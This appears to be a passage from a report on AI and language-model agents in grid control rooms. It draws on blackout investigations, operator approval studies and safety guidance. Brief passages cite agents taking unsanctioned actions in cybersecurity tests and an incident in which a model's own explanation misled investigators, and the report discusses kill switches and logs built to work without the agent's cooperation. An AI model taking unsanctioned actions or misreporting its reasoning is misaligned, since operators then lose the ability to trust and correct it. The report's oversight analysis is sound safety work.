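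In a third group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The published differences imply that about 46 percent of the unrequested actions went through, only slightly more than when a person had to approve every action. These figures cannot be applied directly to a control room. The participants were not operators, the tasks were simulated, and some participants may have approved an unrequested action because they thought it was useful.

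*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that oversight varied with time pressure and trust. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired operator's habitual approvals as permission.

Rejecting proposals is also unrewarding when the agent is usually right. Suppose an operator catches 80 percent of an agent's errors but rejects 5 percent of its correct proposals. Out of 10,000 proposals with 100 errors, the operator would reject 80 wrong ones and 495 correct ones. About six in seven rejections would be mistaken, even though the operator's review is useful. If managers make operators explain the delay from each mistaken rejection, operators will soon learn to approve.

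### Tests with grid operators and control-room staff

There is little evidence on language-model assistants in grid control rooms. There seems to be no published experiment in which certified grid operators approve or refuse a language-model agent's proposals, some of which are wrong. The closest tests involve other kinds of software, few operators, or people from other industries.

Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a neural network that recommended ways to resolve contingency violations (*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, 2022). A power systems engineer with control-room experience worked through six scenarios in a simulated control room, with and without the tool. The tool did not significantly change the engineer's speed or number of actions, partly because the engineer often disregarded it.

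This was understandable, because the tool identified places by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name, and some of its advice departed from normal practice. A test with one participant cannot show how operators in general would behave, but it shows that people can ignore a tool as well as trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce aversion to algorithms, so a utility has to watch for both.

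TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, has tested GridOptions, a tool its operators use. It searches for ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours and shows several of them. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who use it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 for completing the set tasks, and their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. The three who also rated workload and usability reported minimal workload and excellent usability.

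These are good usability results, but the tests included no poor advice, so they didn't measure whether operators catch the tool's mistakes. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches to operate, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the tool is right, but operators who do so could miss an error in the switching sequence that the drawing would show.

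The largest control-room experiment of this kind used a simulated chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One group had an AI aid that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed recovery steps. A comparison group had the same alarm ranking and on-screen procedures without the AI aid.

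In the two easier scenarios, the group with the AI aid reacted and recovered faster. In the hardest, where alarms flooded in and the reactor could overheat, that group acknowledged more alarms but showed no other significant improvement. Amazu and colleagues report p-values rather than effect sizes, so the size of the benefit is unclear. With only 21 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit in the hardest scenario. It did not test what happens when the aid gives wrong advice.

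More evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* covers the project's work up to September 2025. It describes 62 measures and 12 scenarios for testing such systems, including ways to assess operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from operators.

### Whether good design can keep the check working

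Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from poor design. Operators could see the raw data, give their own view before seeing the agent's, and practise working without the agent. Each measure could plausibly help, but the evidence is uneven.

A realistic simulator with real crews is the best setting for testing what operators should see. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* draws on three such studies, in which licensed nuclear operators used displays that showed what the automatic systems were doing. The work supports making automation visible, but a display of a controller's action is easier to read than an agent's explanation of a plan.

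Showing people more of an AI agent's work has not reliably helped them check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's step-by-step record. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A grid operator would probably benefit more from seeing independent measurements beside the agent's proposal than from reading a longer account of its reasoning.

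GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* predicts that this will reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the AI. Operators have to compare the options, so they can't just approve by reflex. But if all the options rest on the same wrong line rating, comparing them will not reveal the error. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster go further and suggest that the operator and AI refine a plan together, but so far this is a design proposal.

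Asking for the operator's view first would keep it independent of the agent's. For example, an operator might have to name the most heavily loaded line and a possible remedy before seeing the agent's answer. This also gives operators regular practice, but it takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. The method seems better suited to a sample of routine decisions, or to planning the next day's switching, than to every proposal in an emergency.

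*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation, which leave part of the work to people, as a way to keep operators involved. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Because operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also expected the most reliable automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

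*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes two kinds of training that PNNL is developing. One is a 12-hour course in critical thinking with simulated grid events. The other is AI training in which operators might study examples that a tool had classified correctly and incorrectly. Fallon does not yet report whether either improves operators' decisions.

The course also offers a practical way to measure how well operators check. It compares the displays an operator opens after an event with an ideal list. The score is the number of correct displays divided by the total number of correct, unnecessary and missing ones. If the ideal list has five displays and an operator opens three of them plus an irrelevant one, the score is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. When an operator is checking an AI agent's proposal, the list could include a display that does not depend on the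 agent's data.

Feedback on missed errors may also help. In the programming study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden errors they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice could explain some of that rise, and participants' confidence became no more accurate.

A utility could give operators similar feedback by mixing wrong proposals with correct ones in simulator drills. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a working system because operators would stop trusting it, but a drill avoids this problem. If several drills included 20 wrong proposals in total, an operator who misses 20 percent would approve about four, while one who misses 70 percent would approve about 14. That difference is large enough to notice. Operators would probably be more alert in a drill than on a quiet night shift, so the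 utility should treat the measured miss rate as a best case.

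## Fast cascades and many devices acting alike

An operator can check an agent's proposal only if there is enough time. The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal both had a slow phase, when people could still act, and a fast phase, when only automatic devices could. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

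### When shedding load could still have worked

By about 15:46 on 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy might still have prevented the blackout, but only by disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. It had no automatic system there to shed load when the voltage fell, and nobody tried to do it manually.

The task force's report gives two deadlines for shedding load. It says in one passage that 15:46 may already have been too late, but concludes elsewhere, from simulations, that shedding 1,500 MW at any time before the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout. The earlier deadline may allow for the time FirstEnergy needed to shed load, since it had to send staff out to disconnect most customers.

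Acting sooner would have required shedding less load. In the simulations, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service. It might not have prevented the line trip at 15:41, because a tree had already grown into that line.

### How the failure left Ohio

For about three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, the grid stabilized after each further loss. Then, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, two more 345-kV lines tripped, cutting northern Ohio off from power plants to its south and west. Cleveland and Toledo began drawing power from Ontario through Michigan.

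The decisive break-up took nine seconds. From 16:10:36, lines across Michigan tripped, followed by the last 345-kV line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania. Power for Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland then had to travel the other way around Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 MW. By 16:10:45, this surge had tripped the lines joining the north-east to the rest of the eastern grid. The separated area had too little generation for its demand and broke into smaller islands, most of which went dark. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

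Protective relays did much to spread the failure. The most common kind on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply and the relay trips the line. A severe overload can have a similar effect. Suppose the ratio is 1 in normal operation and the relay trips the line when the ratio falls below 0.5. If an overload lowers the voltage to 80 percent of normal and raises the current to 170 percent, the ratio is 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.47, and the relay trips the line even though there is no short circuit.

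Each relay monitors several zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line, and the relay trips the line immediately for a fault there. Zone 3 reaches far beyond the end of the line, as a backup in case equipment there fails to clear a fault, and the relay waits one or two seconds before tripping. To reach that far, the relay must respond to a smaller drop in the ratio, so an overload is more likely to register as a distant fault.

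Sammis-Star tripped this way, and 13 more important lines followed in less than five minutes. Zone 3 relays tripped some of them, and zone 2 relays in Michigan, which engineers had set to reach just as far with no deliberate delay, tripped the rest. All of the relays worked according to their settings. The task force called them the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the blackout's spread.

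Without those settings, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged into something below. One line near Canton lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. The task force thought the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and shed load. So the time available to decide depended partly on how engineers had set the relays years earlier. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on high-voltage lines for this reason.

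Fast tripping also helped contain the blackout. Relays opened two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York early in the surge, which helped shield most of PJM's area. Relays and generator protection also kept expensive equipment intact for the restoration.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout had a different electrical cause and a much shorter fast phase. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that both countries lost their entire load, more than 31,000 MW in total.

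Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it by producing reactive power.

Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Suppose a plant generates 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar, the unit of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar and the voltage rises. If it disconnects because the voltage is too high, it absorbs none, and the voltage at neighbouring plants rises further.

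The first significant voltage swings began at 10:30. Around midday, power also started to oscillate between parts of the European grid. The French and Spanish operators followed an agreed protocol and damped the oscillations. Their measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the Spanish reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and could not reconnect the rest in time.

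| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three generation losses add up to 2,010 MW, less than 8 percent of the load that Spain lost. Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

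One plant with a different setting can start such a chain, which can then continue because the other plants have similar settings. Suppose ten plants each raise the voltage by half a percentage point when they disconnect. Nine are set to disconnect at 110 percent of nominal voltage, and the tenth is mistakenly set to 109.5. If the voltage reaches 109.8 percent, the tenth plant disconnects and raises it to 110.3, so the other nine disconnect too. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings in Spain departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

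The cause of the blackout remains politically sensitive because much of the generation that disconnected first was solar and wind. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. ENTSO-E's findings support this view, since its panel found no single root cause and also faulted conventional power plants for ineffective voltage control.

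### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' equipment can act in unison too. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the part of PJM's grid served by the utility Dominion. Power Magazine describes six faults in that event, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection cleared all six correctly. The data centres' own protection and control settings, not utility equipment, disconnected them from the grid.

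Most of the data centres did not disconnect at the first fault. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) describes a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy in data-centre protection, in which equipment tolerates two dips and disconnects at the third. This is a reasonable way to protect one building's computers, but many buildings on the same grid experienced the same three dips and disconnected together.

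Losing demand pushes the frequency up, since generators briefly produce more than customers use. The 2003 task force estimated that a change of 1,000 MW moves the frequency of the eastern grid by about 0.031 Hz, so 1,500 MW should move it by about 0.047 Hz. In 2024, the recorded frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, almost exactly that much above the normal 60 Hz. The deviation was small, but the local voltage also rose to 107 percent of nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

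PJM reports a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and its largest so far on 22 July. After the July loss, PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows. The chair of its operating committee said the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

None of these events caused a cascade, but they are a concern because planners did not foresee them. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) refers to numerous such losses since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, none of which the planning studies had predicted. A contingency analysis that removes one line or generator at a time will not show what happens when dozens of separate customers disconnect at the same time.

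On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, only the third it has ever sent. It lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators, including yearly stability studies for areas with large computing loads, and direct communication with the sites. Recipients had to reply by 3 August but do not have to carry out the actions, and the alert does not go to the data centres themselves. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that these losses and oscillations happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

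### What an agent could do before a cascade

A language-model agent that needs ten seconds to read the data and choose an action could have made one decision in Spain between the first and second large losses. After that, it would have had only about a second, too little time for another decision. An automatic switch that connected the reactors at a set voltage would have been faster, and engineers could have tested it beforehand. An agent would have been more useful in the two hours before the losses in Spain, or in the hour when FirstEnergy was losing its lines.

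In that slower phase, the hard step is often taking a disruptive precaution on uncertain evidence. Suppose shedding S megawatts would prevent a blackout of B megawatts with probability p. If every megawatt lost does equal harm, shedding is worthwhile when p is greater than S / B. The 2003 blackout cut off 61,800 MW, so shedding 1,500 MW would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 2.4 percent chance of preventing the blackout. For 500 MW, the threshold is 0.8 percent.

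These thresholds are low, and they would be lower if the calculation included how long the outages lasted, because some areas were without power for four days. But nobody knew p that afternoon. If one in 100 such afternoons ended in a large blackout, and shedding always prevented it, shedding 500 MW would be justified and shedding 1,500 MW would not. An agent whose estimate was wrong by a factor of three could easily recommend the wrong action, and large blackouts are too rare for anyone to check how accurate its estimates are.

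Waiting gives operators clearer evidence of a problem, though they then have to disconnect more demand to contain it. The danger near Cleveland was obvious by 16:05, but by then FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect up to three times as much demand as would have been enough before 15:41.

People are also likely to judge the two possible mistakes differently. When an operator sheds load, everyone can see the resulting blackout, but nobody can prove that it prevented a larger one. Operators who fear for their jobs may therefore be reluctant to shed load. An agent may learn the same reluctance, even without that fear, if its developers train it on operators' past decisions or penalise every unnecessary disconnection.

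An agent might do more good by recommending small precautions that keep more disruptive steps available. FirstEnergy began sending staff to substations at 15:48. If an agent had recommended this at 15:10, staff could have been in place well before the Sammis-Star line tripped, ready to disconnect customers. If the alarm had been false, they would have made an unnecessary trip.

Even an easy precaution can conflict with another one. Reconnecting the Spanish shunt reactors a few minutes earlier would have lowered the voltage. That would have helped if the danger was overvoltage, but if the oscillations had returned, the voltage might have dropped too low again. An agent that considered only the latest problem could have made the next one worse.

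### Many agents acting at once

The relays, renewable plants and data centres each followed a rule that made sense for a single device.

| Devices | Shared rule | Purpose for one device | Effect when many followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays, 2003 | Trip the line when voltage divided by current is low | Back up failed protection elsewhere | 14 lines tripped in under five minutes |
| Solar and wind plants, 2025 | Disconnect when the voltage is too high | Protect the plant | Each loss raised the voltage for the others |
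| Data centres, 2024 | Disconnect at the third voltage dip | Protect the computers | About 1,260 MW left the grid together |

AI agents could share more than a single threshold. If many utilities, power plants or large customers bought agents from one vendor, those agents might use the same model, instructions and data, and receive the same update on the same night.

Suppose 100 agents each control 30 MW of demand, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly disconnecting it during a disturbance. If their errors are independent, the expected loss is 30 MW, and the chance that ten or more disconnect together is less than one in ten million. If the agents always err together, the expected loss is still 30 MW, but the chance of losing all 3,000 MW is 1 percent. Testing one agent at a time would show a 1 percent error rate in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

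Agents can also cause trouble when each one's decision is sensible on its own. If ten agents see the same 100 MW overload and each removes 100 MW, they remove 1,000 MW in total and overshoot by 900 MW. In general, if N agents each correct a fraction k of an error at the same moment, the remaining error is (1 − Nk) times the original. The error shrinks only if Nk is between 0 and 2, so ten agents must each correct less than a fifth of it. An agent that doesn't know how many others are responding can't work out its share.

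The evidence that AI agents would behave like this on a grid is thin. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, examines a smart grid in which many agents trade and manage electricity. It identifies several possible patterns, including herding, in which trading agents move together and destabilise prices, and tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

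This is a constructed scenario based on earlier research, and Darius and colleagues say the field is at its beginning. The scenario shows that such failures are conceivable but includes no estimate of how likely they are. There seems to be no published simulation of many language-model agents controlling parts of the same transmission grid during a disturbance.

On real grids, devices with similar fixed rules have acted together and done harm. The tests with security alerts suggested that systems built on one language model may also share blind spots. It is still conjecture that agents from one vendor would make the same harmful decision at the same moment and control enough equipment for it to matter. No public record describes a fleet of that size, and the AI that issued commands in Xinchang was a pilot in one county.

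Agents built on language models could disconnect a large amount of power at once even if their behaviour varies. In Anthropic's reruns of its most serious security incident, the same model went ahead in only about 45 percent of cases. If a misleading notice gave each of the 100 agents in the example a 45 percent chance of disconnecting its 30 MW, the grid would lose about 1,350 MW, nearly as much as in the 2024 data-centre event.

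Using different models should help more. In the simulated nuclear control room, no replayed attack defeated all four models. But different models may still receive the same weather forecast, price signal or faulty line rating. The 2003 relays belonged to several companies but still reacted alike to the same surge.

### The case for fast, coordinated control

Supporters of automation can argue that the grid needs more devices acting together, provided engineers coordinate them. The overshoot in the example disappears if a central controller assigns each of the ten agents a tenth of the correction. Proportional responses can also reduce a disturbance that all-or-nothing disconnections would make worse.

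The investigations offer good evidence for this view. In 2003, automatic load shedding helped keep most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces powered after they separated from the rest of the grid. In Ohio, a scheme to shed load at low voltage might have prevented the cascade. Such schemes typically act a few seconds after voltage falls to a set level between 89 and 92 percent of normal. Voltage at the Star substation had fallen to 90.8 percent before the Sammis-Star line tripped, so a scheme set at the upper end of that range would have operated.

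In Spain, the measures France and Spain agreed on damped the oscillations, although operators took minutes to carry them out. The later overvoltage resulted partly from too little automatic control, because the renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage and staff had to switch the reactors by hand. ENTSO-E recommends stronger dynamic voltage control and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes, and considers these solutions already technically feasible.

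Automatic action can still fail if it comes at the wrong time or responds to the wrong problem. Between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50, relays around Cleveland shed about 1,750 MW of load because the frequency was falling. Shedding 1,500 MW five minutes earlier could have averted the cascade, but by then even the larger amount was too little to save the area. In New Brunswick, a scheme designed for the loss of a particular line cut 380 MW of generation during the surge, although the line was still in service. The task force also concluded that special schemes to split the grid at chosen points would not have worked that day.

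This evidence supports fast devices with fixed rules that engineers can simulate and test, but it does not show that a language-model agent should make decisions during a cascade. An agent could help months earlier by comparing the settings of thousands of devices to look for combinations that would fail together. Power Magazine reports that some Spanish power plants seemed to have kept the manufacturer's default settings instead of using the full range of voltage support in the grid rules. A routine comparison might have caught this. But if every plant then adopted settings recommended by the same agent, one mistake by the agent could affect all of them.

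## Safeguards the investigators recommended and how they carry over to AI

Investigations of past blackouts and attacks led to dozens of recommendations about alarms, data, training and access to control systems. Many suit AI agents with little change, although the investigators had ordinary software and people in mind. Some became binding rules, in one case 13 years after the blackout that prompted the recommendation, and others apparently never did.

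### What the investigators recommended

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations in 2004. Fourteen concerned institutions, 17 endorsed and extended steps that NERC had already ordered, 13 covered physical and computer security, and two applied to Canadian nuclear plants. The task force considered mandatory reliability rules the most important step. At the time, NERC could not fine a utility that broke its rules, and its $13 million budget came indirectly from the companies it oversaw.

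Several recommendations dealt with the tools that had failed. NERC had told FirstEnergy to run its contingency analysis every ten minutes and MISO to give its staff a live view of which lines were in service. The task force wanted control rooms to have wide-area displays that did not rely on the EMS for data. It also wanted independent experts to test and certify every EMS and SCADA system each year, and IT staff at FirstEnergy and MISO to tell operators and get their consent before making changes that affected how well the monitoring tools worked.

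NERC required operators to do five days of emergency drills a year, in addition to other training. The task force recommended that operators and IT staff also learn to recognise when automated systems behave abnormally. It suggested testing whether operators could cope with unforeseen situations, since a written exam tests only what they know.

FirstEnergy had to develop the ability to cut 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. The task force also asked lawmakers to protect operators from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines, and it asked regulators to state publicly that such load shedding was not a sign of failure.

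The security recommendations came from visits to control centres, where investigators found loosely controlled access and unnecessary software services left running. Some utilities left their energy management system out of their risk assessments because they regarded it as a "black box". The task force recommended giving access only to people whose jobs required it, and putting one authority in charge of all access, including suppliers' connections.

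After the 2011 blackout, FERC and NERC recommended that utilities share more real-time data with their neighbours and run their tools often enough to plan for the next failure. They said a utility that loses its contingency analysis should tell its coordinator and neighbours. They also said utilities should prepare for an overload before the first transformer fails, which Imperial had not done.

The investigators of the attack on Ukraine's grid advised utilities to require a second proof of identity for remote log-in, separate control networks from office networks, and prepare to run the grid by hand. The attacks in Poland ten years later exploited some of the same weaknesses, so CERT Polska's findings support much the same measures.

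### Which recommendations became rules

Congress made reliability standards enforceable in 2005. FERC certified NERC the following year to develop and enforce them, and the first standards became mandatory in 2007 (FERC, 2026). Canadian provinces adopt NERC's standards separately. The Québec regulator's list, *Reliability Standards Put into Effect on July 1, 2026 and Applicable Functions* (Régie de l'énergie, 2026), includes standards on tree clearance, line ratings, relay settings, operator training and disturbance recorders, all subjects that appear in the 2004 recommendations.

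A rule on silent alarm failures took much longer. *TOP-010-1* requires each transmission operator and each balancing authority (an organisation that matches generation to demand) to have a monitor that notifies its operators "when a failure of its Real-time monitoring alarm processor has occurred". A companion standard, IRO-018-1, requires the same of reliability coordinators. NERC dates FERC's order on both standards to 22 September 2016.

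The requirement seems to be current. Québec's list shows a revised version, TOP-010-1(i), in force in July 2026. Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, lists upcoming changes to the US standards, and none due before October 2028 replaces it.

TOP-010-1 does not require the monitor to be independent of the alarm software, or specify how it should detect a failure. A heartbeat might therefore satisfy the rule, although a full test alarm would be more reliable.

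NERC's petition for the two standards also covers the quality of real-time data and analysis, which was a problem for MISO in 2003. NERC's *IRO-002-5*, since replaced by a newer version, required coordinators to have monitoring systems on redundant infrastructure, with particular emphasis on alarms, though redundancy alone did not keep FirstEnergy's alarms working in 2003.

NERC's standards do not seem to include the yearly independent certification of EMS and SCADA systems. Such a programme could have been extended to test AI agents before utilities connected them.

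### Whether the rules worked

The 2011 blackout repeated several failings of 2003, including missing or failed tools and operators who could see little of neighbouring systems, even though mandatory standards had been in force for four years. The task force had already found that the 2003 blackout shared causes with earlier ones, and that some utilities had not applied the lessons from those.

Imperial's contingency analysis predicted the overload, but the utility did not prepare for it. Better tools could not have fixed this, and a rule that only requires a utility to run the analysis does not ensure that anyone acts on the result.

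The amount of warning also depends on how often the calculation runs. NERC's standards now require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. In Ohio, 26 minutes passed between the first and second line losses. A check every 30 minutes would have had an 87 percent chance of falling in that gap and, if it did, would have given 13 minutes' warning on average. A check every ten minutes would have given FirstEnergy at least 16 minutes' warning.

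North America has not had another cascade as large as the one in 2003, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked. If such blackouts happened about once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 23 years would be e<sup>−23/20</sup>, or 32 percent, even with no improvement. NERC counted 42 losses of EMS functions in 2024, so the underlying failures continue. None of them interrupted customers' supply, which is more encouraging than the absence of another large cascade.

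Communication remains a problem. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* reports that regulators have added "insufficient or ineffective use of Operating Instructions" to their risk priorities for 2026. Operating Instructions are orders to change or maintain the state of grid equipment. The task force had called some communication on the day of the 2003 blackout ineffective, unprofessional and confusing.

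If rules for AI agents take as long as the alarm monitor requirement did, utilities will be using the agents for years before the rules take effect. Until then, adopting the safeguards would be voluntary, as following reliability rules was before 2007.

### Equivalent safeguards for an AI agent

Most of the old safeguards have a fairly direct equivalent, but few of the equivalents have been through a realistic test.

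| Past failure | Recommendation or rule | Equivalent for an AI agent | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarms stopped without notice | A monitor that warns operators when the alarm processor fails | Liveness test: a realistic test alarm goes through the agent to the operator's screen | Familiar for ordinary software; no published control-room test with a language model |
| Alarms stayed frozen after a restart | No changes to monitoring tools without operators' consent | Functional check after every restart or update | No published test on a grid agent |
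| Control rooms relied on incomplete or wrong data | Displays with data feeds independent of the EMS | Independent data to check the agent's proposals | Worked well on one simulated local circuit, less well when records were wrong |
| Intruders opened breakers through valid accounts | Access only for people whose jobs require it | Limited command rights, enforced outside the model | Approval rules held in simulation, but no action there operated a breaker |
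| Staff could not trust their networks after an attack | Readiness for manual operation | A way to disconnect the agent without its cooperation | No published control-room test |
| Operators lacked practice in emergencies | Five days of emergency drills a year | Practice without the agent | Supported by research on other automation; no published trial with language-model agents on a grid |
| Investigators lacked complete, synchronised records | Synchronised recorders and kept data | Records of what the agent read, proposed and did | Logging is routine, but no public inquiry has used such records to explain a grid failure |

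The functional check has to cover new versions of an agent as well as restarts. Suppose a utility gives every new version the same 300 simulated alarms. The old version misses 1 percent, or about three, and the new one misses 3 percent, or about nine. If the utility holds back any version that misses more than five, it will catch the worse version about 88 percent of the time. It will also hold back a version whose miss rate is still 1 percent about 8 percent of the time, but then it only has to repeat the test.

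Even this check would miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software. The 300 alarms should therefore include floods of alarms, stale data and false messages. The utility also has to replace some of the 300 regularly, because a supplier could tune an agent to a fixed set, deliberately or not.

To disconnect an agent, operators need a switch that blocks its commands in the system that carries them. Asking the agent to stop is not enough, since it may be frozen, misled or under an intruder's control. Operators must also cancel any commands already queued.

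The moment when operators disconnect an agent can also matter. Suppose an agent is moving a town's supply from one power line to another. If it disconnects the old line before connecting the new one, stopping it halfway leaves the town without power. Connecting the new line first avoids this. A gate could therefore require that the grid be safe after every step of a sequence, so that operators can interrupt it at any point.

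Operators also have to notice that something is wrong. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, cites an AISI report in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. AISI contained the worst case within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm. In Ohio, the cascade began only an hour after the first line loss.

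Drills without the agent should include losing it in the middle of an emergency. This is harder than starting a shift without it, because the operators have to find out what it has already done and what it was about to do. Utilities could use part of the five days for this, but it is an open question whether that is enough practice for people who work with an agent the rest of the year.

### Records of what the agent read and did

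The task force's investigators spent a lot of time putting thousands of data items in order because many recorders were not synchronised. Some data had never been collected, so parts of the cascade may never be fully explained. The task force recommended synchronising recorders by GPS and asked utilities to keep data from automated systems for a minimum period.

An agent's records need the same accurate clock. In Spain in 2025, the second and third large losses of generation came one second apart. If an agent's clock had been two seconds slow, its log would have shown it responding to the third loss before that loss happened.

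Investigators would need the measurements, messages and documents the agent read, the version of the model, its instructions, and the results its tools returned. They would also need each action the agent proposed, who or what approved it, the command sent, and how the equipment responded. If any of this is missing, they may be unable to tell whether the agent misread good data, which calls for a change to the agent, or reasoned correctly from bad data, which calls for a change to the meters or records.

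The agent's own explanation is less useful than these records because it can be misleading, as it was in Anthropic's most serious incident. Investigators would do better to give the same model the recorded inputs many times and see how often it makes the same decision. They can do this only if the supplier has kept that version of the model, so a utility's contract should require the supplier to keep it.

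The records also have to survive an attack on the agent. A utility can send each record, as soon as it is made, to a separate computer that the agent cannot change. The same practice would have preserved the logs that the Polish plant's operators erased when they reset their controllers.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The most detailed official guidance on AI in control systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It applies to critical infrastructure in general and explicitly covers AI agents and language models.

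The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" to mean protection from physical harm to people or property. Deciding whether to energise a line while a crew may be working on it is clearly a safety decision, and drafting a maintenance report is not. Load shedding is harder to classify because it protects the grid but may cut power to someone who depends on medical equipment at home. A cautious reading would keep language models out of load-shedding decisions.

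There seems to be no public evidence that a language model is reliable enough to make safety decisions on a real grid, so the burden of proof should stay with whoever wants to give it that role. Someone could reasonably argue that the position is already too strict, because models have improved since December 2025 and Xia's tests showed that recent ones can notice false readings without being told to look. But those tests used a small simulated circuit with clearly labelled data.

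The agencies also expect language models to work mainly in business networks, possibly on data exported from the control system. They prefer designs that send data out of OT without giving the AI a permanent way back in. An agent could still summarise alarms and recommend actions, but an intruder who took it over could not use that connection to reach the breakers. This would not stop false readings from reaching the agent or bad advice from reaching the operator.

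Several recommendations from CISA and its partners closely match the earlier ones. The agencies want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. If an agent used an operator's account, investigators could not tell whether the agent or the operator had opened a breaker. They also advise owners to set performance limits below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass the AI.

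Staff should learn to check the AI against other sources, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills they will need when the AI fails.

The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established tool would do the job. Buyers should then ask suppliers whether a product contains AI, whether it works without a constant internet connection, and whether the owner can turn the AI features off.

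The guidance is weakest on human approval. The agencies recommend keeping a person in the loop and say this helps catch errors, but they do not explain how to measure whether it does. They warn that an AI system with active control can make a problem worse before operators notice, and suggest safety limits and alternative sensors as points where a person can step in. They also say it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

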